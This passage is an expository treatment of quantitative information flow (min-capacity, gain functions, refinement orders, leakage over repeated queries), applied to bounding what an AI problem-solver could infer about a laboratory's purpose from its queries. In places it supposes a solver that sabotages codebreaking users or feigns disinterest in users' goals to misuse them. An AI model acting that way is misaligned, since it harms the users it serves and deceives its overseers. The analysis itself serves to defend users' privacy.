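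In principle, an outsider can work out an agent's gain function by watching which information the agent prefers. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, proved that a finite number of such preferences is enough to identify every action the agent would take and the beliefs under which it would take it. If the agent values a detailed report no more than a vaguer one, the same action must be best under all the beliefs that the extra detail would separate, whereas a strict preference for the detailed report means that its choice of action changes somewhere between those beliefs. Preferences alone can't fix the size of the payoffs, because doubling them all leaves the preferences unchanged. A few measurements of how much more the agent values one source than another are enough to determine the payoffs, except for any part that doesn't depend on what the agent does.

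The proof assumes an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, maximises expected gain and faces a known, finite list of possible secrets. It also takes the agent's preferences as given, but a solver that meant to misuse its users' goals would have good reason to appear uninterested in them.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) analyses the choices that language models say they would make across many scenarios, and finds that these stated preferences fit a consistent utility function better as models become more capable. This approach could help estimate how much an AI values different outcomes. But it relies on what models say, and a gain function also needs a list of the actions that would bring those outcomes about.

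That list changes whenever a system gets a new tool, and a longer list doesn't always make information more valuable. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) gives the example of a doctor treating a hand that may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone out of place. At first the doctor can only do nothing or put on a cast. If the insurer starts covering surgery, which is best only when the doctor is confident of a displaced break, information becomes at least as valuable as before, whatever the doctor believes and whatever the test. If the insurer covers gentle exercises instead, some information loses its value, because the exercises are a reasonable choice when the doctor is unsure, and a test that shifts the doctor's beliefs only slightly no longer affects the treatment.

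Whitmeyer proved that adding one action makes all information at least as valuable as before only if the action is "refining". A refining action is the best choice under some beliefs, and the same existing action was previously best under all of them. Surgery is refining, but the exercises are not, because they replace doing nothing under some beliefs and the cast under others.

The solver that can interfere with codebreakers shows how much additive leakage can depend on the solver's available actions, even when the queries stay the same. Its leakage was 0.1875. If it could also use a drastic form of sabotage that gains 3 against codebreakers and loses 9 against anyone else, the leakage would triple to 0.5625. If the added option were instead a mild precaution that gains 0.5 whatever the user's purpose, the leakage would halve to about 0.094.

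De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, found that one decision problem makes every piece of information at least as valuable as a second problem does exactly when the first is equivalent to the second plus a separate, parallel decision, with the two payoffs added. The sabotage option meets this test, but the precaution does not. The sabotage option is worth as much to the solver as a side bet that gains 2 if the purpose is codebreaking and loses 8 if it isn't.

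A developer who leaves an action off the list may get a figure that is too high or too low, so the figure can't be treated as an upper bound. Even a complete list would go out of date. Alvim and colleagues point out that knowing someone's favourite dish may be harmless today, but medical researchers keep finding new links between diet and disease. Instead of guessing the gain function, they look for the largest leakage that any gain function could produce. For multiplicative leakage and non-negative payoffs, this maximum is finite and easy to calculate.

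## Bounds for any prior knowledge and any correlated secret

A developer seldom knows a solver's prior beliefs about a user's goal, and knows even less about what the solver might do with that goal. A channel's *capacity* is the largest leakage it allows under any prior, so a channel with a small capacity leaks little whatever the observer's prior. *Min-capacity* is the capacity for min-entropy leakage, and it limits much more than the chance of a correct guess.

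### Adding up the column maxima

A channel's min-capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the largest entries in each column. In the laboratory's table, these entries are 1/2 for optimisation, 3/4 for differential equations and 3/4 for number theory. They add up to 2, so the min-capacity is 1 bit.

Braun and colleagues proved the formula in 2009, and the proof is short. Write C(x,y) for the entry in row x and column y. After seeing a problem, the solver's average chance of guessing correctly is

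V(X|Y) = Σ_y max_x p(x) C(x,y).

No p(x) is larger than the prior vulnerability V(X), so putting V(X) in place of every p(x) can only raise the sum:

V(X|Y) ≤ V(X) × Σ_y max_x C(x,y).

For any prior, one observation can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most the sum of the column maxima. If all the secrets are equally likely, every p(x) equals V(X) and the two sides are equal, so an even prior reaches this maximum. The laboratory's min-entropy leakage under an even prior, 1 bit, is therefore also its min-capacity.

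A solver that starts out 40% sure of the most likely purpose will therefore be right at most 80% of the time after one problem. If it starts out more than half sure, the bound is above 100%, so it is useless.

The bound also applies only to the average over problems. A number theory problem makes the solver certain that the purpose is codebreaking, even if it had put the probability at one in a million. The min-capacity is still 1 bit, because if that estimate was accurate, the solver would almost never receive such a problem. Local differential privacy is a stricter measure that limits how much any single observation can reveal. It compares the largest and smallest entries in each column, and it is infinite for the laboratory because some purposes never produce a differential equation or a number theory problem.

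### The Miracle theorem

The 2012 paper that introduced gain functions also contains what researchers call the Miracle theorem, which states that min-capacity is an upper bound on multiplicative g-leakage for every prior and every non-negative gain function. The developer can therefore use this bound without knowing which gain function fits the solver.

The proof resembles the previous one. The solver's best expected gain after seeing a problem is

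V_g(X|Y) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x p(x) C(x,y) g(w,x).

Replace each entry C(x,y) with the maximum of its column, m(y). No payoff is negative, so this can only raise the total. Since m(y) is the same for every secret, it can move outside the inner sum:

V_g(X|Y) ≤ Σ_y m(y) × max_w Σ_x p(x) g(w,x) = V_g(X) × Σ_y m(y).

The four aims in the previous section leaked 1, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.32 bits, all within the laboratory's 1 bit.

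Strong prior beliefs don't guarantee a smaller leak. With codebreaking removed from the table, the solver that was 80% sure of the vaccine and 10% sure of each of the battery and the rocket had a min-entropy leakage of zero. But the column maxima of that smaller table are 1/2 and 3/4, so the min-capacity is log₂1.25, or 0.32 bits. In 2014, Alvim and colleagues showed how to construct an aim that reaches the bound for any such prior, by making the gain from each correct guess inversely proportional to the probability of that secret. In this example, the gain is 1/8 for correctly naming the vaccine and 1 for correctly naming the battery or the rocket. Before the problem arrives, every guess has an expected gain of 0.1. Afterwards, the solver guesses the vaccine if it sees an optimisation problem and the battery if it sees a differential equation, which raises its average gain by a factor of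 1.25, to 0.125.

Min-capacity is also an upper bound on Shannon leakage, but not the other way around. Suppose there are two equally likely purposes and a problem points to the right one 51% of the time. The min-capacity is about 0.029 bits and the Shannon leakage about 0.0003 bits. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* proves that the ratio of min-capacity to Shannon leakage grows without limit as the 51% approaches 50%, so no fixed safety factor can turn a Shannon figure into a bound on guessing.

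### When a wrong move has a cost

The Miracle theorem excludes negative payoffs, but real observers often lose something when they guess wrong. *Quantitative approaches to information protection* (2014), a set of lecture slides, includes an observer who gains 1 for a right guess, loses 1 for a wrong one and may decline to guess. This observer's expected gain differs between two of Smith's programs, although both leak about 61 of 64 bits by min-entropy. The all-or-nothing program is worth 1/8 to the observer, who guesses only when the whole secret appears. The program that always hides the last three bits is worth 0, because a guess among eight possible values is usually wrong and the observer does better to decline. The observer's expected gain before seeing either program's output is zero, so there is no meaningful ratio to bound.

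Even when the ratio exists, it can exceed the bound. Suppose the solver that gains 1 by interfering with codebreakers and loses 1 by interfering with anyone else now gets 0.01, instead of 0, for leaving the laboratory alone. Observing the channel's output then raises its best expected gain from 0.01 to about 0.196, so a channel with a min-capacity of 1 bit leaks 4.3 bits. The proof fails at the replacement step because multiplying a negative payoff by a larger table entry lowers the total.

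The bound holds again once the payoffs are shifted. Alvim and colleagues proved that adding a constant to every action's payoff for one secret doesn't change the additive leakage. Here, the analyst adds 1 to the original payoffs of both actions whenever the purpose isn't codebreaking. Interfering then has a payoff of 1 for codebreaking and 0 otherwise, while leaving the laboratory alone has a payoff of 0 for codebreaking and 1 otherwise. These are the payoffs for the codebreaking question in the previous section, which also had an additive leakage of 0.1875.

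The shifted payoffs are all non-negative, so the theorem applies again. The best expected gain starts at 0.75 and can at most double, so the additive leakage can't exceed 0.75. But larger penalties need larger shifts, which weaken the bound. For the solver that could gain 3 or lose 9 by sabotage, the same method gives a bound of 6.75, although knowing the purpose with certainty would raise its expected gain by only 0.75.

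Alvim and colleagues also found a limit on additive leakage that applies directly to negative payoffs, if the analyst knows the prior and each action's best and worst payoffs differ by at most 1. The limit is the average distance between the solver's beliefs before and after it sees the problem. This distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. For the laboratory, it is 0.15 after an optimisation problem, 0.25 after a differential equation and 0.75 after a number theory problem. Weighting these distances by how often each field arrives gives a limit of 0.3125. The shifted version of the interfering solver meets the payoff condition, so the limit applies, and its actual leakage of 0.1875 is not far below it.

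Finding the worst prior for additive leakage is much harder than for multiplicative leakage. Even for an observer who only wants to guess the secret exactly, deciding whether some prior makes the additive leakage exceed a given threshold is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for large tables. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* shows that this observer's chance of a correct guess can't rise by more than 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, where c is the min-capacity in bits. This bound is easy to compute, and for the laboratory it is 1/2.

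### Maximal leakage

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, by Ibrahim Issa, Aaron Wagner and Sudeep Kamath, derives the column formula from a different starting point. They wanted a measure that assumes as little as possible about the observer. Their observer sees Y, which depends on X, but wants to learn some other quantity U, and the system's designer doesn't know how U is related to X.

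One of their examples is Secure Shell, a protocol for logging in to a remote computer, which transmits each keystroke as the user types it. An eavesdropper can't read the keystrokes but can time them. Here X is the timing and U is the password. Earlier researchers had used such timings to cut the number of passwords an attacker must search by a factor of at least 250.

*Maximal leakage* is the logarithm of the largest factor by which Y can raise the chance of guessing U, over every possible U. Although U may have any number of values, Issa, Wagner and Kamath proved that maximal leakage equals the logarithm of the sum of the column maxima, excluding rows whose prior probability is zero. It therefore equals min-capacity whenever the prior doesn't rule out any secret.

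The proof that some U reaches this figure uses a construction called "shattering", which splits each secret into equally likely pieces. For the solver that is 80% sure of the vaccine, the vaccine is split into vaccines for eight different diseases, each with a probability of 10%. The disease is assumed to have no effect on the field of the problem. With the battery and the rocket, there are now ten possibilities at 10% each. After an optimisation problem, the solver's best guess is one of the diseases, and after a differential equation it is the battery or the rocket. Its chance of being right rises from 10% to 12.5%, the same factor of 1.25 as before. The payoff of 1/8 for naming the vaccine therefore represents a solver that also has to name the disease.

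Issa and his colleagues then considered observers who choose U after seeing Y, make several guesses, need only an approximate answer, or maximise a non-negative gain function. They got the same formula in each case.

### Secrets that no query mentions

U can be any secret correlated with the problems, even indirectly, whether or not it is a detail of the user's purpose. It could be the laboratory's source of funding, its country or its director's politics. Bordenabe and Smith (2016), in *Correlated secrets in quantitative information flow*, call the leakage of such a secret *Dalenius leakage*, after the statistician Tore Dalenius.

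In the usual account, Dalenius demanded in 1977 that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that a reader couldn't have learned without it. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork later proved that no useful database can meet this demand. In her example, someone knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that gives that average then reveals Turing's height to them, although he isn't in it. The same problem affects any useful database, because there is always some outside knowledge that a reader could combine with the database's answers to learn a fact about somebody.

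Dalenius may never have made the demand. Smith (2014), in *Connections between g-leakage and the Dalenius desideratum*, pointed out that the 1977 paper defined disclosure roughly this way but rejected the aim of preventing it altogether. "A reasonable starting point is to discard the notion of elimination of disclosure," Dalenius wrote. He proposed weighing the amount of disclosure against the benefit of the statistics, which is close to the aim of quantitative information flow.

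Zero leakage about correlated secrets can't be achieved, but the leakage has an upper limit. If funding influences the laboratory's purpose and the purpose influences the problem, the two channels, from funding to purpose and from purpose to problem, form a *cascade*. The probability that a military laboratory sends a differential equation is the average of the entries in column E, weighted by how often the military funds each purpose. An average can't exceed its largest entry, so each column maximum of the combined channel is at most the corresponding maximum in the laboratory's table. The same is true of the sum of the maxima. By the Miracle theorem, one problem therefore leaks at most 1 bit about funding, or about anything else connected with the problem only through the purpose, for any prior, correlation or non-negative gain function.

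Alvim and colleagues proved this bound in 2014, along with a version for additive leakage. They also proved that a cascade never leaks more than its first channel, because the second channel only processes the first one's output. *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025) deals with networks of linked variables, of which a cascade is a simple case.

Suppose the military funds the rocket and the codebreaking, and civilian bodies fund the vaccine and the battery. If all four purposes are equally likely, each row of the combined channel is the average of two rows of the original table.

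| Funding | O | E | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Civilian | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0 |

The column maxima are 3/8, 5/8 and 3/8, which add up to 1.375. One problem therefore leaks log₂1.375, or 0.46 bits, about military funding, and the solver's chance of guessing the funder rises from 50% to about 69%. If the military stopped funding rockets and paid only for codebreaking, the maximum in column N would be 3/4 and the min-capacity would rise to 0.81 bits. A different correlation changes the leakage but can't raise it above 1 bit.

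The limit depends on the assumption that funding affects the problem only through the purpose. If military laboratories also preferred certain notation, a problem could reveal its funder in a way the purpose table doesn't record. The analyst would then need a table with a row for each combination of purpose and funder, and that table's min-capacity could be higher.

The logarithm of the sum of the column maxima is the tightest bound that covers every correlated secret. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) proves that, for any prior, some correlated secrets have leakage arbitrarily close to this bound. The proof splits the prior into ever smaller equal pieces, much as shattering does.

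Smith showed that any non-negative gain function can stand for a correlated secret that the observer is trying to guess exactly. Multiplying each payoff by the prior probability of its column, then scaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives the joint probabilities of the two secrets. This answers the objection that some gain functions look too contrived to worry about.

For the solver that gets half credit for confusing the battery and the rocket, this recipe could describe four companies that commission the laboratory's work. The vaccine and codebreaking companies each commission 20% of the projects, always in their own field. The battery and rocket companies each commission 30%, with a third of those projects in the other's field. Seeing one problem raises the solver's chance of naming the company from 30% to 47.5%, a leakage of 0.66 bits, which is exactly the leakage under half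 credit. An analyst who cares only about exact guesses but can't rule out any correlation therefore has to account for every gain function. Bordenabe and Smith give methods for a tighter bound when the analyst knows how likely each value of the two secrets is, but not how the secrets are linked.

Princeton CITP's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* describes an attack through correlations that worked on real data from Gowalla, a social network in which people shared their locations. The researchers used the records of a user's friends to infer the user's sensitive locations from answers protected by differential privacy. Differential privacy adds noise to hide any one person's record, but noise calibrated to a single record doesn't hide the friends' records well enough. A developer could make the same mistake by calculating the min-capacity for only one part of a query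 when the solver also sees the rest.

### What broad training adds

A solver can learn about military funding from a differential equation only if it knows which purposes the military pays for. An AI that has seen only mathematics may not know that funding exists. A solver trained on a lot of human text has read about who pays for rockets, which companies make batteries and which countries employ codebreakers. It can apply these correlations to every problem, as Dwork's reader applies the fact about Turing.

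The cascade bound holds for both solvers. The developer doesn't have to list the correlations a model picked up in training, and the bound still holds if someone discovers a new one later. This is the theory's most useful feature for a system whose knowledge nobody can fully inspect.

But the bound limits only the factor by which a problem improves the solver's chances. Broad training can also raise the solver's starting chance. If two solvers receive a problem through the laboratory's channel, one that starts with a 1% chance of naming the user's employer can reach at most 2%, while one that starts at 30% can reach 60%. The min-capacity is 1 bit in both cases. A developer who reports only the min-capacity would miss most of the difference between a solver that knows nothing about people and one that knows a lot.

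### Counting possible messages

The column formula doesn't require a prior, but it does require the probabilities in the table, which nobody has for real problems. A looser bound requires only the number of possible observations, which is the number of columns. No entry in a channel exceeds 1, so the column maxima add up to at most the number of columns, and the min-capacity is at most the logarithm of that number. With three fields, the bound is log₂3, or about 1.58 bits, while the true min-capacity is 1 bit.

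This *counting bound* covers every fact about the user, including facts unrelated to the purpose. The solver learns about the user from a query only through the message it receives, so the message can serve as the middle step of the cascade. Because the solver sees the message exactly, the min-capacity of that step is the logarithm of the number of possible messages. A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads, usually a word or part of one. The table treats each token as one word from a vocabulary of 50,000.

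| What a user may send | Possible messages | Counting bound | Highest chance of guessing a one-in-a-million secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name of one of three fields | 3 | 1.58 bits | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| One of 1,000 approved problems | 1,000 | 10 bits | 1 in 1,000 |
| One token | 50,000 | 15.6 bits | 1 in 20 |
| A problem of 1,000 tokens | 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 15,600 bits | Certain |

For a short menu, the bound is a strong guarantee. Whatever a solver already knows, receiving one of three field names can at most triple its chance of guessing the user's employer, nationality or plans. The count of possible messages has to include everything the solver can observe. If each field name arrives with a time of day accurate to the second, each name has 86,400 possible times, and the bound rises from 1.58 bits to 18.

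For free text, the bound is too loose to be useful. Picking out one person from everyone alive takes about 33 bits, and a problem of 1,000 tokens could carry more than 400 times as many. The bound is still too loose after excluding the gibberish that makes up most 1,000-token sequences and that nobody would send. Even if real problems were so predictable that each token amounted to a single yes-or-no choice, the bound would be 1,000 bits.

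Better mathematics can't lower the figure if the bound must cover every secret, because the text of the problem is itself a secret and the solver has to read it. If the bound covers only secrets connected with the text through the user's goal, the min-capacity is also at most the logarithm of the number of goals. The table has one row per goal and each row adds up to 1, so the column maxima can't add up to more than the number of goals. With a million possible goals the limit is about 20 bits, just enough to identify the goal. A useful bound for free text requires limiting what the solver can store, narrowing the interface, or knowing something about how people's goals affect what they write.

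## Comparing two query interfaces

A developer who can't usefully quantify how much free text leaks may still be able to show that one interface never leaks more than another. Suppose a program deletes the variable names from every problem before the solver sees it. The solver can't learn more from the edited problems than from the originals, because it could have deleted the names itself. This argument doesn't depend on the solver's prior, its gain function or any estimate of what users send.

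### Interfaces that sort secrets into groups

The idea is simplest for deterministic channels, where each secret always produces the same observation. Such a channel sorts the secrets into groups, and the observer learns only which group the secret is in. *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering* (McIver, Morgan and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which one channel reveals a person's country of birth and another also reveals the state in some cases. The second channel splits some of the first channel's groups, so anyone who sees its output also knows the country.

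Malacaria proved that the only way for one deterministic channel to leak at least as much as another under every prior is to split the other's groups. The result holds for Shannon leakage, the chance of a correct guess and the expected number of guesses. To see why, suppose channel D puts two secrets in the same group and channel C separates them. Under a prior that allows only those two secrets, C reveals the secret and D reveals nothing, so D leaks less than C under that prior.

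Many pairs of interfaces cannot be ranked, because each interface separates purposes that the other groups together. For example, one might reveal only whether the laboratory's purpose is civilian (vaccine or battery) or military (rocket or codebreaking), and another only whether the laboratory is building a device (battery or rocket).

### Processing the output

When chance is involved, the analyst needs a more general definition. Interface A is a *refinement* of interface B if someone could produce A's output by processing B's output, without looking at the secret again. In symbols,

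A = BR,

where R is a channel with a row for each output of B and a column for each output of A. B followed by R is a cascade. (McIver and colleagues use the word in the opposite direction.)

Suppose the laboratory's interface no longer shows the solver the field of each problem, only whether it is "continuous" (differential equations) or "discrete" (optimisation or number theory). R turns E into "continuous" and both O and N into "discrete", which gives this table:

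| Purpose | Continuous | Discrete |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Battery | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Rocket | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Codebreaking | 0 | 1 |

The column maxima add up to 1.75, so the min-capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.81. If the four purposes start out equally likely, the label "discrete" raises the solver's probability of codebreaking only to 1/2, whereas a number theory problem previously made the solver certain of it.

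Since a cascade never leaks more than its first channel, a refinement never leaks more than the original, for any prior and any gain function. McIver and colleagues prove this by comparing strategies. A solver that sees B's output can apply R to it and then use any strategy it would have used with A's output, with the same expected gain. It may do better by using the extra detail in B's output. The argument also works for negative payoffs. It holds whether leakage is measured as a ratio or a difference because, as Alvim and colleagues note, both start from the same prior gain and so rank channels the same way.

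The guarantee also covers rare messages that reveal a lot, which an average can hide. *Refinement Orders for Quantitative Information Flow and Differential Privacy* (2020) proves that a refinement never increases the vulnerability after the most revealing observation. The guarantee also holds over repeated independent problems, because the solver can process each output in turn.

### The Coriaceous theorem

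The converse is harder to prove. If A never leaks more than B under every prior and gain function, then A is a refinement of B. Alvim and colleagues proved a special case in 2012 and left the rest as the "Coriaceous Conjecture", which McIver and colleagues proved in 2014. So whenever A is not a refinement of B, some solver would learn more of value from A than from B.

The proof constructs such a solver. It treats A, and every table that processing B can produce, as a point whose coordinates are the table's entries. The tables produced from B form a convex set, because choosing at random between two ways of processing B is itself a way of processing B. If A lies outside this set, a flat surface separates it from the set. Rescaling the surface's coefficients to lie between 0 and 1 and arranging them in a table gives a gain function for which A is worth more to the solver than B under a uniform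 prior.

The statistician David Blackwell had proved essentially the same theorem in 1951, for people choosing between experiments. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) states that one experiment is at least as useful as a second in every decision problem exactly when adding noise to the first can produce the second. Economists call the second experiment a garbling of the first. McIver and colleagues reached the result through earlier work on probabilistic programs and don't cite Blackwell. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) prove Blackwell's theorem with the same kind of separating surface.

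Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) point out in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* that the analyst can simplify the comparison by fixing any one prior that gives every secret a nonzero probability and varying only the gain function.

Varying only the prior isn't enough. McIver and colleagues give two channels with three secrets each:

| Secret | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
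| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4, 3/4 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

A's min-entropy leakage is never greater than B's under any prior, but A is not a refinement of B. Suppose the secrets are equally likely and the solver only has to guess whether the secret is number 3. Always answering "no" is right 67% of the time, and B's output can't improve on that, but A's output raises it to 69%. Rauh and colleagues note that a channel can also have less Shannon leakage than another under every prior without being a refinement of it.

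### Two interfaces that neither refines

One interface reports whether a problem is "continuous" or "discrete", and the other reports only whether it is number theory. The second returns "yes" 3/4 of the time for codebreaking and never for the other purposes. Its column maxima are 3/4 and 1, so its min-capacity is 0.81 bits, the same as the first interface's. If the purposes are equally likely, both interfaces give the solver a 44% chance of naming the purpose.

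Neither interface refines the other. The number theory interface gives the same output for a vaccine as for a battery, so no processing of that output can reproduce the difference that the continuous-or-discrete interface shows between them. In the other direction, R would have to turn "discrete" into "yes" 3/4 of the time to match the codebreaking row. But a vaccine team's problems are "discrete" half the time, so R would sometimes output "yes" for them, which the number theory interface never does.

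By the Coriaceous theorem, each interface must therefore be the leakier one for some solver. Two simple questions show this, with an even prior:

| What the solver wants to know | Chance of being right before | With "continuous or discrete" | With "number theory or not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the purpose codebreaking? | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |
| Is the purpose a battery or a rocket? | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6875 |

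A developer who doesn't want the solver to identify codebreakers should choose the "continuous or discrete" interface, because it doesn't help the solver tell who they are. A developer who is worried about exposing engineering firms should choose "number theory or not".

For larger tables, linear programming can test for refinement. It finds the best solution to a problem whose conditions are all linear equations or inequalities. Here the unknowns are the entries of R, and the conditions are that no entry is negative, each row adds up to 1, and BR equals A. The program either finds an R or shows that none exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tables.

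If no R exists, another linear program can find a gain function that shows why. Its unknowns are the payoffs, each between 0 and 1, and it maximises the solver's advantage from having A instead of B. When A is the number theory interface and B is the continuous-or-discrete interface, it returns exactly the codebreaking question. *Refinement Orders* instead uses a quadratic program to find the table closest to A that processing B can produce, and takes the difference between the two tables as the gain function.

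Exact refinement is a demanding condition, since a single contrived solver is enough to break it. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) uses statistician Lucien Le Cam's *deficiency*, which measures how nearly exact refinement holds. The analyst chooses R to make BR as close as possible to A, then records the largest error in any row, where a row's error is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

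The best way to imitate the number theory interface using the continuous-or-discrete one is to turn "discrete" into "yes" half the time, which leaves an error of 0.25. Imitating the continuous-or-discrete interface using the number theory one leaves an error of at least 0.15. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the number theory interface can therefore be worth at most 0.25 more to any solver than the continuous-or-discrete one, and at most 0.15 less. A developer could accept an unranked replacement if this error, called the deficiency, were small enough.

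### Ranking realistic designs

A developer can't run these programs on real problems without a channel table for them. But showing refinement doesn't always require the table. If known software computes one interface's output from another's, then A = BR holds whatever the entries of B are.

If an interface accepts free text, a developer could add software that translates each problem into a formal language and puts it in a normal form, so that different wordings of the same problem become identical. The software could then replace names with numbered symbols and constants with placeholders. Each step uses only the output of the previous one, so the version with symbols and placeholders is a refinement of the normal form, and both are refinements of free text.

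| Interfaces compared | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free text; normal form computed from it | Normal form never leaks more | Software needs only the text |
| Normal form; the same with names and constants stripped | Stripped form never leaks more | Software needs only the normal form |
| A batch in the user's order; the same batch sorted alphabetically | Sorted batch never leaks more | Software needs only the batch |
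| Free text; a formal statement the user writes | Open | The formal version may contain details the text omits |
| Free text with names removed; normal form with names kept | Open | One keeps the writing style, the other keeps the names |
| Free text in a fixed order; normal form in the user's order | Open | One keeps the wording, the other keeps the order |

For the open pairs, the ranking depends on unknown probabilities. A solver might identify the user's native language more easily from free text with the names removed, but the user's employer more easily from the normal form with the names kept.

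The rankings don't give the size of the reduction, which could be zero. If users choose between "solve" and "find" at random, regardless of their goals, merging the two wordings doesn't change the leakage. But McIver and colleagues proved that if processing loses information about the secret, Shannon leakage falls under every prior that gives each secret a nonzero probability.

The rankings also assume that users send the same problems through both interfaces. Users who know that software will strip names may write more freely, and the software may miss some of what they add. Sorting also requires the interface to collect the whole batch before the solver answers anything. If users choose later problems after seeing earlier answers, imposing a fixed order changes which problems they send, and the theorem no longer ranks the two interfaces. The number of bits the order can carry depends on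 the length of the stream.

The processing also must not depend on the secret. According to *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024), a garbling adds the same noise in every state. An example adapted from Rauh and colleagues shows that an intermediary can break this rule if it knows its clients and tries to disguise them.

Suppose a hospital always sends statistics problems, a weapons laboratory always sends geometry, and a drug company sends geometry two times in three and statistics otherwise. Their prior probabilities are 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. The intermediary replaces every problem from the hospital or the drug company with one drawn from the pair's combined mix, so both now send statistics two times in three. This reduces Shannon leakage from 0.66 bits to 0.31.

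But the change helps a solver that gains 1 for correctly naming the drug company or the weapons laboratory, and nothing when the client is the hospital. Before the change, its best expected gain is 3/8 whether or not it sees the problem. After the change, seeing the problem raises its best expected gain to 1/2, because the drug company's problems look less like the weapons laboratory's.

Even when the processing ignores the secret, the theorem assumes that the solver could do the processing itself. McIver and colleagues compare a channel that outputs the square of a secret prime with one that outputs the secret prime multiplied by a larger random prime. Each output determines the secret, so each channel refines the other. But taking a square root is easy, while nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product of two large primes on an ordinary computer. Similarly, software that does a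 hard calculation to put a problem into normal form could give the solver a clue that it couldn't have extracted from the original text.

Refinement also ranks interfaces only by leakage, not by how useful the answers are. An interface that sends the solver nothing is a refinement of every other interface, but it can't get any problems solved. Stripping constants can make answers less useful too. If the solver returns a general formula, a battery team can put its constants back in, but many differential equations can only be solved numerically, which requires the constants from the start. A developer has to measure this loss separately by sending the same problems through both interfaces and comparing the answers.

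## How leakage accumulates over a sequence of queries

The laboratory has sent only one problem so far. A real laboratory might use a solver for years, and an interface that leaks little per problem could still eventually reveal the laboratory's purpose. How quickly that happens depends on how people choose their problems and on whether the solver's answers affect what they send next. The worst case is a solver that remembers every problem it receives.

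### A solver that only watches

Suppose the laboratory draws each problem independently from its row of the table, and the four purposes start out equally likely. To find the leakage from two problems, the analyst makes a new table with a column for each ordered pair of fields. Each entry is the product of two entries from the old table, so a vaccine team sends an optimisation problem and then a differential equation with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

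The largest entry in each new column is 1/4 for OO, OE and EO, 9/16 for EE and NN, 3/16 for ON and NO, and 0 for EN and NE. These sum to 2.25, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂2.25, or 1.17 bits. The first problem leaks 1 bit, the second adds only 0.17 bits, and later problems add even less.

| Problems received | Chance of naming the purpose | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 bit |
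| 2 | 56% | 1.17 bits |
| 3 | 58% | 1.22 bits |
| 10 | 65% | 1.38 bits |
| 100 | 74.8% | 1.58 bits |
| Unlimited | 75% | log₂3 = 1.58 bits |

The solver can identify a codebreaking team almost at once, because such a team has only about a one in a million chance of sending ten problems without any number theory. Telling the vaccine team from the battery team takes longer, because both send a mixture of optimisation and differential equations and the solver has to estimate the proportions. The solver can never tell the battery team from the rocket team, because their rows are identical, and having to guess between them limits its overall chance of identifying the right goal to 75%.

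*Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks* (Backes and Köpf, 2008) proved the general result for Shannon entropy. Over a long stream, the frequency of each observation settles at its probability in the secret's row, so an observer who watches indefinitely learns the row but can't distinguish between secrets whose rows are identical. In one of the paper's examples, an observer keeps seeing randomly chosen binary digits of a key without knowing their positions. In the long run, the observer learns how many digits are 1. For an eight-digit key, that count gives about 2.5 of the 8 bits of information in the key.

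*Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, by Michele Boreale and Francesca Pampaloni, proves the same for every continuous, concave measure of uncertainty, including Shannon entropy, guessing entropy and the chance of a wrong guess. If the secrets fall into K groups (three for the laboratory), the Shannon leakage can't exceed log₂K bits under any prior, and the chance of a correct guess can't rise by more than 1 − 1/K.

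This ceiling depends on rows being exactly identical. Suppose a rocket team sends optimisation problems 26% of the time, while a battery team still sends them 25% of the time. K is then 4 and the ceiling rises to 2 bits. The solver would need about 12,000 problems to tell the two teams apart with 90% accuracy, which is more than one laboratory is likely to send, though a large company could send that many. A developer can't confirm from a sample that two rows are identical, so using the lower ceiling means assuming that they are.

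Backes and Köpf simulated small versions of a circuit that some encryption schemes use, and found that enough measurements of its running time revealed the whole key. The first measurement revealed almost half of the information about the key, and later ones added less. The standard defence, blinding, which scrambles each message at random before the computation, slowed the leak but did not stop it.

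### What the order adds

When the laboratory draws its problems independently, their order reveals nothing, so the solver need only count how many optimisation problems, differential equations and number theory problems it has received. A stream of 100 problems has 5,151 possible sets of counts, so the leakage is at most log₂5,151, or 12.3 bits. Counting all 3¹⁰⁰ possible sequences would give a much looser bound of 158 bits. The 12.3-bit bound holds for any number of purposes, whatever the entries in their rows.

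The argument comes from research on timing attacks. Backes and Köpf set out the model, in which blinding makes the running times independent for a fixed key. In a 2016 thesis, Doychev credits Köpf and Dürmuth with a simple formula for it: n measurements with b possible running times leak at most (b − 1) log₂(n + 1) bits. For 100 problems from three fields, the formula gives 13.3 bits, slightly more than the exact count. *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) gives tighter bounds for min-entropy leakage. It also proves that a public-key system keeps semantic security, a standard form of security, if it combines blinding with *bucketing*, which delays each result until one of a few fixed times.

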